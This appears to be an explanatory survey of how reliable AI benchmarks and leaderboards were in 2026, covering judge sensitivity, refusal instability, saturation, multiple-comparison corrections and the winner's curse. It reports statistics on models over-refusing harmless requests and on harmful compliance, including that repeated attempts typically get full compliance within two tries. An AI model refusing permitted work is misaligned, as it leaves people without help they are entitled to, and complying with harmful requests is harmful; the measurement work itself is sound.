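Even a carefully corrected answer key may not be enough to rank models that score near the top of the scale. In *English Word Sense Disambiguation in 2026*, Philippov, Salman and colleagues (2026) audited a test in which models choose the dictionary meaning of a word in a sentence. Several models picked out suspicious items, and three professional lexicographers reviewed them independently, with two votes needed to settle an answer. They changed 211 labels and removed 56 items. The best model then scored 95.6%, and paired statistical tests found no significant difference between the top three model families. The lexicographers agreed only moderately on the hard items (Fleiss' kappa = 0.54). Some of the dictionary's distinctions were too fine for experts to apply consistently, so rechecking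 the same labels would not produce a dependable key. Merging closely related meanings raised both the experts' agreement and the models' accuracy.

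## How reliable safety benchmarks are

In most safety benchmarks, the model receives a request, often a harmful one, and a judge decides whether it refused or gave a harmful answer, so there is no answer key to correct. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (Yu, Engelmann and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 79% rely mainly or entirely on pass rates. The benchmark papers typically report these rates without confidence intervals. 94% of the papers mention uncertainty, but usually only in a disclaimer.

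Safety benchmark scores vary with the choice of questions and from run to run, as other benchmark scores do. Judges also often disagree about what counts as harmful, and on some datasets nearly every model passes nearly every item. "Safer" is ambiguous too, because a model that refuses more harmful requests may also refuse more harmless ones.

### How often refusals change between runs

Larsen (2026), in *The Instability of Safety*, sent 876 harmful requests to four models with 7 to 12 billion parameters, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge labelled each response as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. Averaged over the models, the label changed at least once in five runs for 7.8% of requests at temperature 0 and 19.4% at temperature 1.

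These flip rates affect a model's score less than their size suggests, because a request counts as flipped even if only one of its five runs gets a different label, and changes in opposite directions partly cancel. At temperature 1, on average only 5.8% of a request's labels differed from its most common label. If changes on different requests are independent, the standard deviation of the refusal rate between runs would be at most about 0.8 percentage points over all 876 requests, and 2.4 points over 100 requests.

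Some of the flips came from the judge, which ran at a temperature of 1. For 154 requests, Qwen 2.5 gave identical responses in all five runs at temperature 0, but the judge still changed its label on nine of them. Other flips were between refusal and partial compliance. Over all 20 runs, 24.9% of requests flipped, but 11.4% did when Larsen counted partial compliance as refusal.

Larsen recommends one run per request at temperature 0 and more at higher temperatures. For Llama 3.1 8B, a single run matched the most common label across five runs 98.7% of the time at temperature 0 and 90.3% at temperature 1. Both figures are slightly too high because the single run was one of the five. This advice is for someone who needs the right label for each request. Someone comparing two models' refusal rates may gain more from adding new requests than from repeating runs.

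Estimating the risk of misuse requires repeated runs, because an attacker can ask again. In 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and request, at least one of the 20 responses complied fully. Larsen estimates that an attacker would need two attempts to get full compliance in a typical one of these combinations.

Copyright requests were by far the least stable. Larsen identified 112 of them by keyword, and for 89% of these, fewer than 16 of the 20 runs gave the same label. None of the 15 requests about self-harm were that unstable. Llama complied fully with 46% of copyright requests but with 5.9% of requests overall. Copyright requests make up 13% of the set, so they seem to account for nearly all of Llama's full compliance.

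### What the judge counts as harmful

*How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?* (Zhang, 2026) tested how much a safety score depends on the instructions given to the judge model. It used 12 judge prompts with the same definition of harm. Six called for a claim-by-claim check of each response, and six called for a single overall assessment. In each group of six, three prompts also gave the judge the persona of an experienced safety evaluator. Each of the four combinations had three wordings. With each prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 graded six models' responses to the 400 requests in HarmBench.

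In Zhang's study, DeepSeek V3's rate of harmful responses ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt, while GPT-4.1's ranged only from 3.2% to 5.2%. Rewording the prompt without changing its structure or persona moved DeepSeek's rate by up to 20.1 points. Zhang had no human labels to compare against, so the study can't show which wording is most accurate.

Most of this variation came from copyright requests, which make up a quarter of HarmBench. The share of copyright responses that the judge labeled harmful varied by 39.6 points across the prompts, while the share in each of the other six categories varied by 0 to 5.4 points. Averaged over the six models, the overall benchmark score varied by about 12 points, and copyright requests can account for about 10 of those points. Zhang suggests that people disagree about whether responses such as paraphrases of protected text are harmful.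 Reporting copyright separately would make the rest of the score much less dependent on the judge's prompt.

In a second test, Zhang divided the prompts among three judge models. GLM-5 classified 14.2% of responses as harmful, and Sonnet classified 7.9% as harmful. The wording of the prompts is enough to explain this difference, even if GLM-5 is no stricter than Sonnet. GLM-5 used only the third wording of each prompt, and Sonnet's average with those wordings in the first test was 17.0%.

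Judges tend to agree on whether a model refused but agree much less on whether an answer was harmful. In *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal* (2026), two judges graded responses from a Gemini model and a DeepSeek model. Cohen's kappa was 0.96 and 0.95 for refusal, but only 0.47 and 0.21 for unsafe compliance. In *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), two judges likewise gave similar rates of over-refusal, meaning refusal of harmless requests, but quite different rates of harmful compliance. The difference is smaller in Larsen's data, where kappa between two judges, calculated from the published counts, is 0.72 for whether a model refused and 0.55 for whether it complied fully.

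A stricter judge can raise the measured rate of unsafe compliance while leaving comparisons between conditions almost unchanged. In a pilot for *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*, switching to a stricter judge raised the overall rate from 6.4% to 17.4%, but the difference between the two conditions fell only from 11.5 to 9.9 percentage points.

*Benchmarking the Benchmarks* found that the safety rankings of 26 small language models shifted substantially depending on the rule for handling ambiguous verdicts. These verdicts were also related to the quality of a model's output, so the choice of rule is likely to affect some models more than others.

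### When nearly every model passes

*Searching for "Harmful Refusal"* (Stewart, Botter and colleagues, 2026) examined HELM Safety, a leaderboard that averages five safety benchmarks, four of which include requests that a model should refuse. The leaderboard's 81 models passed an average of 92% to 94% of the items on three of these four (SimpleSafetyTests, AnthropicRedTeam and the harmful half of XSTest) and 67% on HarmBench. The three saturated datasets might still distinguish between weaker models, but among these 81, HarmBench provides most of the information about which models refuse harmful requests.

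Whether a benchmark counts as saturated depends on which models are tested and how saturation is defined. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) tested 53 models on 56 capability and safety benchmarks. The open models ranged from 0.5 to 685 billion parameters. They called a benchmark saturated if the best model led the median model by less than 5% of the scale, and only four of the 56 benchmarks met this definition.

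High pass rates are a particular problem in safety because rare failures may be what matters. Suppose one model gives harmful answers to 1% of 400 requests and another to 2%. The second fails twice as often, but on only four more requests. Even if the second model fails on every request the first does, so that the models differ on only four requests, all four would favour the same model 12.5% of the time by chance. Detecting this difference 80% of the time would take about 800 requests if the first model failed only on requests that the second also failed, and about 2,300 if their failures were unrelated.

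### Refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones

Rivera and colleagues tested whether eight safety benchmarks measure one ability or several. They estimated a separate ability for each model on each benchmark, using the 134 models with complete scores. They then applied factor analysis, which looks for a smaller number of underlying abilities that could explain the correlations between benchmarks. One ability explained 47% of the variance, two explained 69%, and three explained 77%:

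- **Refusal strictness.** HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and AHB, which reward refusing harmful requests, are at one end of this scale. OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards answering harmless requests that look harmful, is at the other. Abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench correlated at 0.89 with each other and at −0.67 to −0.77 with ability on OR-Bench-Hard.
- **Truthfulness.** This covers TruthfulQA and Do-Not-Answer, and is almost unrelated to refusal strictness (a correlation of 0.01).
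- **Contextual harm.** This covers AdvBench and Health-ORSC, whose abilities correlated at 0.58. It is related to refusal strictness, with a correlation of 0.65.

The evidence for a third ability is weaker than for the first two. One version of a standard test supported only two, and Rivera and colleagues regard "at least two" as the robust conclusion. AdvBench and Health-ORSC are also the only benchmarks of the eight whose graders search the response for set phrases, so they may correlate partly because of how they are scored.

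Al Hasan and Biswas found no such trade-off. Among 21 open-weight models, rates of over-refusal and harmful compliance correlated at −0.03 (95% interval roughly −0.46 to 0.41), so chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference from Rivera and colleagues' results. The choice of models may explain it, since a few models that do badly on both measures can hide a trade-off among the rest. For example, Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter model from India, refused 41% of harmless requests on OR-Bench and still gave unsafe answers to 12% of toxic ones. Together, the results suggest that strictness and over-refusal often go together, but that a model can be good or bad at both refusing harmful requests and answering harmless ones.

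A model's refusal rate alone is a poor measure of safety. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested leading models on biology research prompts and scored them with Youden's J, the refusal rate on requests a model should refuse minus the rate on requests it should answer. Grok 4.20 refused about half as often as Claude Opus 4.7 but had a higher J. Kimi K2.6 refused most often, but its J was near zero because it refused both kinds of request at nearly the same rate.

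The trade-off can also make an average of several safety benchmarks unreliable. Models' abilities on Rivera and colleagues' eight benchmarks had an average correlation of only 0.10, which gives a Cronbach's alpha of 0.47 if each benchmark counts as one item. The average correlation among HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard was −0.18, because a model that gains on the first two tends to lose on the third. A ranking from 25 well-chosen items correlated at 0.79 with the ranking from this three-benchmark average.

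Reversing the OR-Bench-Hard score before averaging raised the average correlation from −0.18 to 0.78 and the agreement between the short and full rankings from 0.79 to 0.96. But the reversed score gives models credit for refusing harmless requests, so although the new average measures strictness more reliably, it is a worse measure of what most people want from a safe model.

### Different behaviours within HarmBench

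Stewart and colleagues tested whether HarmBench itself measures separate abilities. They fitted item response models to 80% of the results and used them to predict the other 20%. The best model with one ability gave the actual results a geometric mean probability of 72%, calculated from the published log-loss of 0.322. A model with separate abilities for direct requests, requests embedded in a longer context, and copyright requests raised this to 77%. A model with seven abilities, one for each topic, did only slightly better than the model with three.

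Copyright was the most distinct category. Ability on direct requests correlated at 0.79 with ability on contextual requests, but at only 0.45 with ability on copyright requests. Stewart and colleagues suggest that reproducing a protected text depends mostly on whether the model memorized it in training. A model that hasn't memorized a song's lyrics can't reproduce them, even if it doesn't refuse the request.

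When the researchers removed the copyright items, separating direct from contextual requests still improved the predictions, but only from about 74.6% to 75.7%. This helps reconcile their results with those of Rivera and colleagues, who treated HarmBench as measuring a single ability but used 296 of its items, apparently without the 100 copyright requests.

Combining these behaviours into one score can create misleading differences between developers. Stewart and colleagues compared OpenAI and Anthropic models with similar overall refusal ability and found 13 items on which one company's models did significantly better. When they matched the models separately on each of the three kinds of request, only one such item remained. The first comparison had probably matched models with different strengths. However, matching on the narrower scores could also have hidden real differences between the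 companies, and the study included only 21 OpenAI models and 11 Anthropic models.

### Why safety rankings disagree

Desai and colleagues first removed the four saturated benchmarks and four whose rankings were distorted by answer formatting. They grouped the rest by the concept each was supposed to measure, then correlated the models' rankings within and between groups. Rankings on capability benchmarks for the same concept consistently agreed, but rankings on benchmarks for refusal, bias or detecting unsafe content often had correlations that were close to zero or negative.

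Agreement among capability rankings doesn't prove that each benchmark measures the intended skill. Rankings agreed about as well between a reasoning benchmark and a knowledge benchmark as between two benchmarks of the same kind, probably because models with more general ability do better on both. On safety benchmarks, similar scoring methods also produced agreement. Across pairs of benchmarks, a shared scoring format predicted similar rankings better than a shared concept did.

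Safety rankings of AI agents show even less agreement. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) ran 12 models on four benchmarks. Kendall's W, which is 1 when all rankings are identical, was 0.10, equivalent to an average correlation of −0.2 between pairs of the four rankings. Agreement would have been statistically significant if the average correlation had been above about 0.26.

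One explanation is that the benchmarks measure safety poorly. Desai and colleagues emphasize another, that safety has several parts that needn't rise and fall together. They compare it to the Apgar score, which adds up scores for five signs of a newborn's condition. A baby can have a strong heartbeat and weak breathing without either measurement being wrong. The four agent benchmarks likewise covered three risks: harmful requests from users, malicious instructions hidden in data, and agents breaking rules to achieve a goal.

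If safety has several parts, Cronbach's alpha is the wrong way to judge an overall score. Suppose a score adds two unrelated parts, with equal variance and a reliability of 0.9 each. Alpha is zero because the parts don't correlate, but the total has a reliability of 0.9 and would change little if measured again. The evaluator should instead check whether each part gives consistent results on its own.

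Some safety benchmarks pass this check in a broad model pool. Rivera and colleagues found that about ten adaptively chosen items reproduced the full rankings on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with correlations of 0.92 to 0.94. Noise therefore can't explain why HarmBench and OR-Bench-Hard rank models in nearly opposite orders. The cause of weak agreement is less clear for many of the benchmarks in Desai and colleagues' comparison. It could be a broad concept, different scoring methods or a poor benchmark, and we can't tell which from the correlations alone.

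An overall score for a concept with several parts also depends on the weight of each part. A plain average gives every item the same weight, however common or serious the problem is. Yu and colleagues propose multiplying a model's failure rate for each kind of request by how often people make such requests. Claude 3 Haiku refused 97.8% of self-harm requests and 84.8% of requests for sexual content, so it failed about seven times as often on the second. These were also over 100 times as common in a large sample of real chats. By this formula, failures on requests for sexual content would be about 800 times as frequent as failures on self-harm requests. (The paper's table gives a smaller figure that doesn't match its formula.) Severity could change the weights again, and only 36 of the 210 benchmarks distinguish between levels of harm.

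### Which safety gaps the evidence supports

Zhang's results show how large a gap needs to be to survive a change of judge prompt. The table gives the difference between two models' rates of harmful responses, in percentage points, over the 12 prompts. The last column comes from resampling the requests 1,000 times, and shows how often at least two prompts disagreed about which model was worse:

| Models compared | Smallest to largest difference | Prompts disagreed |
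|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V3 minus GLM-5 | 5.0 to 15.3 | 1% or less |
| GLM-5 minus Kimi K2.5 | 3.0 to 12.0 | 11.1% |
| GPT-4.1 minus MiniMax M2 | 0.0 to 5.0 | 51.5% |
| Kimi K2.5 minus GPT-4.1 | 0.0 to 12.5 | 55.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 minus Kimi K2.5 | −0.6 to 6.6 | 67.9% |
| GLM-5 minus Claude Sonnet 4.6 | −1.8 to 7.2 | 83.6% |

DeepSeek had the highest rate under every prompt, and its last place is secure for this set of requests. The middle of the ranking is much less certain, and Sonnet's position needs particular caution because Sonnet was also the judge. MiniMax's lead over GPT-4.1 is not established, although Zhang describes MiniMax's first place as stable. MiniMax had the lowest rate, or tied for it, under every prompt, but in about half of the resamples the order of the two models depended on the prompt.

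The last column is a strict test, because it counts as disagreement even if only one prompt out of 12 gives a different result. Kendall's rank correlation between two prompts averaged 0.89, which means that two prompts ordered fewer than one of the 15 pairs of models differently on average. But each model answered each request only once, so the test doesn't measure how much the responses vary between runs.

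In Larsen's results, Qwen3 8B refused 92.5% of the harmful requests, and the other three models refused 78.5% to 81.3%. The 11-point gap between Qwen3 and the next model is clear, with a standard error of about 1.6 points even without pairing the models' results by request. The other three are too close to rank from their percentages alone. Qwen3's higher rate shows that it is stricter on these requests, many of which concern copyright, but not that it handles harmless requests well.

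Larger differences in safety training are easier to detect. *When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) used Petri, an automated auditing tool, to compare ordinary models with versions altered to remove their refusals. The two groups' scores for concerning behaviour differed by about one point on a ten-point scale. The paper reports that ten runs reduced the variation between reruns to less than 0.1 points. That figure is too low because it comes from comparing subsets of the same ten runs with their overall average. Based on the single-run figures, the average of ten new runs would typically be off by about 0.1 to 0.2 points, which is still small enough to detect a one-point difference.

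To claim that one model is safer overall, an evaluator needs to show that it does better on one kind of failure and no worse on the others. Al Hasan and Biswas's OR-Bench results include clear cases of both success and failure by this standard:

| Model | Refused harmless requests | Gave unsafe answers to toxic requests |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.80% | 0.16% |
| Llama-3-8B | 11.12% | 0.30% |
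| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 0.26% | 29.71% |
| Airavata-7B | 40.70% | 11.70% |

Qwen gave far fewer unsafe answers than Airavata and refused far fewer harmless requests. It also refused far fewer harmless requests than Llama, with a similarly low rate of unsafe answers. Llama and DeepSeek each did much better than the other on one of these two measures, so ranking them requires judging how many unnecessary refusals are worth accepting to prevent one unsafe answer.

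## How often leaderboard gaps exceed the noise

On a benchmark with a thousand or more questions, gaps of more than about 5 points between models usually exceed the noise, but gaps between neighbouring models near the top of a leaderboard often don't. In 2026, several researchers counted how many published gaps exceed the noise. Their counts allow for question noise and, where each model answered every question once, for the run noise mixed in with it. Most leave out prompt noise and assume that the answer key is correct.

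### The resolution ratio

Kotawala compares the number of items in a benchmark, $N$, with the number it would need, $N^*$, to have an 80% chance of detecting a true gap as large as the observed one:

$$q = \frac{N}{N^*}$$

A gap is resolved if this resolution ratio is at least 1. Detecting the 2-point gap between A and B takes about 2,700 items, but the benchmark has 500, so the ratio is 0.18.

This standard is stricter than statistical significance, because the observed gap must reach the minimum detectable gap of 2.8 standard errors, not 1.96. A gap that is just significant therefore has a resolution ratio of $(1.96/2.8)^2$, or 0.49. On HellaSwag, for example, Gemma-7B leads Llama-3-8B by 0.46 points over 10,042 items. The usual McNemar's test gives a p-value of 0.049, which is just significant, but the resolution ratio is 0.50.

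For a single pair of models, the ratio contains the same information as the significance test. It mainly shows how much larger the benchmark would have to be for the gap to be significant.

Kotawala first applied it to five models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on four tasks from the first version of the Open LLM Leaderboard. Of the 40 comparisons, 11 were unresolved. These were all seven gaps of 2 points or less and four of the ten gaps between 2 and 5 points. All 23 larger gaps were resolved.

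On MMLU-Pro, which has 12,032 items, four of the nine gaps between neighbours in the top ten were unresolved, although one of the four was significant (p = 0.007). The size of a gap was a poor guide to how many items were needed to resolve it, because some of the models were closely related. Two versions of calme were 1.2 points apart and disagreed on only 364 items, so about 1,700 items would have been enough to resolve the gap. Reflection-70B and Arcee-Blitz were 1.9 points apart but disagreed on 3,134 items, so resolving their gap would take about 5,800.

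Treating the 14 subjects as groups raises the number of unresolved gaps from four to six of nine. One of the two additional gaps is 6.6 points. Resolving it would take only 433 items if they were independent, but it takes 13,621 because the lead comes mostly from a few subjects. The gap is still about 2.6 standard errors, so it is statistically significant even though it is unresolved.

### Testing many pairs at once

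A leaderboard of ten models contains 45 pairs. If all ten were equally good, testing every pair at the 5% level would still produce about two significant differences on average. Anyone who searches the whole table for differences therefore needs to correct for multiple comparisons, though this isn't necessary when testing a single pair chosen in advance.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% by the number of tests, so with 45 pairs each probability must be below 0.0011. This keeps the chance of even one false difference below 5%. Holm's method gives the same guarantee but is slightly less strict, because it relaxes the threshold after each difference it accepts. The Benjamini–Hochberg method controls something else, the expected share of false differences among those reported. It sorts the $m$ probabilities from smallest to largest, finds the largest $k$ for which

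$$p_{(k)} \le \frac{k}{m}\times 0.05$$

and accepts the first $k$ differences.

Bonferroni correction raises Kotawala's count of unresolved comparisons on the Open LLM Leaderboard from 11 to 14 of 40, because each comparison needs about 2.1 times as many items. On MMLU-Pro, the count stays at four of nine. An operator who retests the models as results arrive, and can stop at any point, needs a different correction, which leaves 14 of 40 comparisons unresolved on the Open LLM Leaderboard and five of nine on MMLU-Pro.

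The choice of correction for multiple comparisons can change which models appear to tie for first place. *CLASHarness* (2026), which tests how computer-use agents handle conflicts with other agents, compared ten models using McNemar tests with a Bonferroni correction. Claude Opus 5 scored highest, at 25.2%, and six other models were statistically indistinguishable from it. One of the six was GPT-5.6 Terra, whose comparison with Opus 5 had a p-value of 0.0015, just above the Bonferroni threshold of 0.0011. With the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, the threshold for that pair would have been at least 0.024, so Terra would have counted as worse than Opus 5.

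Correcting for multiple comparisons can also leave no significant differences between models. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026) scored models on 610 conversations about mental health and made ten paired comparisons among five leading models. Two of the gaps were significant before Holm's correction, and none were afterwards. The comparisons account for uncertainty from the choice of conversations and use the average of three judges' grades.

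### Why the winning score is too high

Each model's score is right on average, but the highest score on a leaderboard is usually too high. A model is more likely to finish first if the questions happened to suit it, so choosing the top score also selects for luck. Xu and colleagues, in *SOTA or Luck?*, call this the winner's curse.

Suppose two models have true pass rates of 50.0% and 50.5%. If each answers 500 tasks and their results are independent, the higher of the two scores averages 51.5%, but the winner's true pass rate averages only 50.3%. The winner's score is therefore about 1.2 points too high on average, and the weaker model wins 43% of the time. If the true rates are 50% and 60%, the better model almost always wins and the inflation nearly disappears.

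To estimate the inflation on a real leaderboard, they resample its tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, which had 173 entries and 500 tasks, the procedure was:

1. Draw 268 tasks at random, allowing repeats, and rank all the entries on them.
2. Take the entry that comes first in this draw, and subtract its score on all 500 tasks from its score on the draw.
3. Average this difference over 5,000 draws, then multiply by $\sqrt{268/500}$, because a smaller set of tasks produces more luck.

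Drawing all 500 tasks each time would underestimate the inflation, because the original scores already contain luck and resampling would treat the gaps that luck created as real. Drawing fewer tasks makes the noise larger relative to those gaps, so near-ties behave more like ties.

Two entries led SWE-bench Verified with 79.2%, which the method estimates was about 0.9 points too high. The adjusted score is 78.3%, compared with 78.2% for the third-place entry. During 2025, the top score rose 13 times, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of those increases were smaller than 0.9 points.

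Those seven records may still reflect real improvements, because each earlier record was inflated too, and part of the inflation cancels out when one record is compared with the next. But a gain of 0.9 points over the previous record proves little, and a paired comparison of the old and new leaders would be a better test.

Xu and colleagues checked the correction on 14 benchmarks by randomly splitting each one in half 200 times. They ranked the models on one half and rescored them on the other. Averaged over the benchmarks, the first-placed model's score was off by 2.38 points, and the correction reduced this error to 0.73. The inflation would be smaller on a full benchmark, because halving the number of tasks multiplies it by about 1.4. The correction can subtract too much when one model is clearly ahead. In the example with true rates of 50% and 60%, it subtracted about 0.2 points when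 the score needed almost no correction.

### Choosing the best of many private versions

A company can create a second winner's curse by testing several versions of a model privately and submitting only the best. The resampling method can't detect this, because the leaderboard doesn't show the other versions. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) cite a documented case in which Meta tested 27 versions of Llama 4 on a platform that ranks models in head-to-head contests, then released the best.

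This inflates a score less when the versions are more similar. Testing 27 nearly identical models gives hardly more chance of a lucky score than testing one. Yang and Chen therefore calculate how many hidden versions there could be with a published lead still significant, given the correlation between the versions' scores. The top model on the first Open LLM Leaderboard led its comparison model by 2.6 standard errors. If the correlation was at least 0.56, that lead would remain significant with up to 17 hidden versions. Allowing for error in the other estimates reduces the number to eight. Yang and Chen have no evidence about how many versions the developer tried.

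### Rank intervals and tiers

The resampled rankings also show how secure each position is. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of the draws, and the third-placed entry in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues report a rank interval for each entry, which covers at least 80% of the ranks it received. For both leaders, the interval was 1st to 6th.

They then group entries into tiers. Working down from the top, an entry joins the current tier as long as all the members' intervals share at least one rank. The first tier on SWE-bench Verified has 13 entries, all of which could plausibly rank sixth. The 13 are not necessarily equally good, and the size of the tier depends on the chosen coverage. With 95% intervals, it grows to 24 entries.

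More than one model shared the top tier on 12 of the 14 benchmarks. The top tier was most crowded on the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has only 50 tasks. It held 19 of 81 models, and the leader's score was inflated by an estimated 3.9 points. The telecom part of tau2-bench, a test of customer-service agents, has 114 tasks and a single clear leader. These figures come from resampling tasks, so they don't account for changes that affect many tasks at once, such as a different prompt or judge.

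### A leaderboard on which most gaps survive

*APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 bookkeeping tasks. After Benjamini–Hochberg correction, 34 of the 36 gaps between pairs of models were significant, even though the benchmark is much smaller than MMLU-Pro.

The main reason is that the models were far apart. The best, Claude Fable 5, scored 56.4% and the worst, Qwen3.5-397B, scored 24.4%, an average gap of 4 points between neighbouring models. The scores were also fairly precise. Each task has about 14 marking criteria, and a model's score is the share it meets, averaged over three runs. The standard error for Fable 5 is about 1.9 points. If each task had been marked only as a pass or fail, a model that passed half of them would have had a standard error of 4.0 points.

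Pairing also reduced the noise. Based on the published intervals, the standard error of the gap between Muse Spark 1.1 and GPT-5.6-Sol would be about 2.7 points without pairing. With pairing it was about 2.0, a reduction equivalent to adding roughly three-quarters more tasks. Even so, two gaps were not significant: this one, at 1.2 points, and the 1.9-point gap between GLM-5.2 and Grok 4.5.

The 34 significant gaps include all 28 pairs of models at least two ranks apart, and all of those were clearly significant. Of the eight pairs of neighbouring models, two failed and three more, with gaps of 3.7 to 3.8 points, passed only narrowly. The corrected probabilities for those three imply that they would fail both Kotawala's 80% standard and the Bonferroni correction. So at least five of the eight neighbouring gaps are unresolved by Kotawala's standard, a larger share than on MMLU-Pro.

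The result also applies only to scores based on the share of criteria met. If only perfect answers count, the top three models score 9.5%, 8.4% and 7.7% on a single attempt, and their intervals overlap almost completely. GPT-5.6-Sol also moves ahead of Muse Spark. The tests may somewhat understate the uncertainty, because they treat the 160 tasks as independent even though each fictional company accounts for 16 of them.

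Two other recent benchmarks differ in how certain first place is. *FrontierMat* (2026), a test of materials research, resampled its problems 10,000 times, and GPT-6 Astra came first among five general-purpose models in 97% of the resamples. On *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), which has 100 programming tasks and gave each model five runs per task, Claude Opus 5.5 led GPT-6 Astra by 3.6 points. The paired 95% interval ran from −1.4 to 9.7, so the order of the top two is uncertain. But Opus 5.5 scored significantly higher than each of the other five models, even after Holm's correction.

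### Why the counts differ so much

The share of gaps that exceed the noise depends on how closely the models are spaced as well as on the benchmark's precision. Suppose ten models have evenly spaced scores, and a gap must be at least 3.3 points to be significant, which is roughly the threshold for A and B. If neighbours are 4 points apart, all 45 pairs differ significantly. If they are 2 points apart, 36 pairs do, and the nine pairs of neighbours don't. If they are half a point apart, only six pairs differ significantly.

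Adding models to a leaderboard tends to make neighbouring ranks less meaningful. Yang and Chen examined 394 neighbouring pairs among the 395 models in their data from the first Open LLM Leaderboard. The typical gap was only 0.17 standard errors, and just three gaps were significant, even before correcting for multiple tests or hidden versions. Kotawala resolved most of the gaps on the same leaderboard, but used only five models.

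The table compares the counts for all pairs with those for models close to each other. Each figure is the number of gaps that passed the test used in that study:

| Leaderboard | All pairs | Close pairs |
|---|---|---|
| APEX-Accounting, nine models | 34 of 36 | 6 of 8 neighbours |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, five models | 29 of 40 | 6 of 17 within 5 points |
| CLASHarness, ten models | 21 of 45 | 2 of 21 in the leading group |
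| MMLU-Pro, top ten | – | 5 of 9 neighbours |
| Open LLM Leaderboard, 395 models | – | 3 of 394 neighbours |

The tests differ in strictness, so the rows can't be used to rank the benchmarks. The CLASHarness figure for close pairs is low partly by definition, because the leading group contains only models that the test couldn't separate from the top model. Both significant gaps among those pairs were between GPT-5.6 Sol and other versions of GPT-5.6.

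Judge-scored leaderboards follow the same pattern. Ayyagari listed 15 expected orderings, such as a newer model beating its predecessor, and eight of them held under every judge and every rerun. Ayyagari used the same questions throughout, so this count accounts for judge noise but not for noise from the choice of questions.

### What an agent's rank compares

Even a gap that clearly exceeds the noise may be due to something other than the models. Huang (2026), in *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?*, notes that an entry on an agent leaderboard combines a model with a scaffold, tools, prompts, a stopping rule and a budget. A claim about the model alone would require testing several models in several scaffolds.

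Three of the top seven entries on SWE-bench Verified use Claude 4.5 Opus, and their scores range from 76.8% to 79.2%. That 2.4-point difference is larger than the 1.8-point gap between Claude 4.5 Opus and Gemini 3 Pro in the same scaffold, live-SWE-agent. All these entries are in the top tier, so either difference could be noise.

Huang also tested whether the order of the top ten entries would hold if each of the 12 software repositories counted equally. At present, repositories with more tasks count more. A lead was considered stable only if it was at least 2 points and its 95% interval excluded zero. Of the 45 pairs of entries, five had a stable lead, one depended on how the repositories were weighted, and 39 were too close or too uncertain. When the intervals were widened to cover all 45 comparisons at once, no pair showed a clear difference.

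The weighting partly explains these counts. A repository with very few tasks now has as much influence as one with many, which makes the scores less precise. The interval for one of the leaders is 14 points wide, about twice the usual width for 500 tasks. Someone interested only in the benchmark's own mix of tasks would find more of the gaps significant.

How a benchmark is run and scored can change the result by far more than sampling error. On the telecom tasks of tau2-bench, o4-mini's success rate ranged from 42.1% to 98.9% across four ways of running the test. On AgentRewardBench, which has people check what web agents did, Claude 3.7 Sonnet came first when experts judged the attempts, but GPT-4o came first when GPT-4o-mini judged them. The choice of model can also depend on cost. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the highest success rate of four systems on tau2-bench, but o4-mini is the better choice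 for anyone willing to give up about 5 percentage points of success to save a dollar per attempt.

### What published scores leave out

The new benchmark papers described here report paired intervals, corrected tests or resampled rankings. But companies and websites often publish scores for a released model without even giving the settings that produced them. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), a system for documenting evaluations, collected 213 results for GPT-5 from 19 organizations, and 202 of them lacked the temperature or the limit on output length. Only 27 of the 213 came from OpenAI, so other organizations made most of the omissions.

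Without those settings, readers can't tell whether two scores are comparable. Three organizations reported GPT-5 scores on MATH-500 that ranged from 84.7% to 98.9%. Question noise can't explain this 14-point difference because the 500 problems were the same, and run noise is far too small to explain it. The organizations probably used different settings, prompts or graders, which a standard error beside each score would not have shown.
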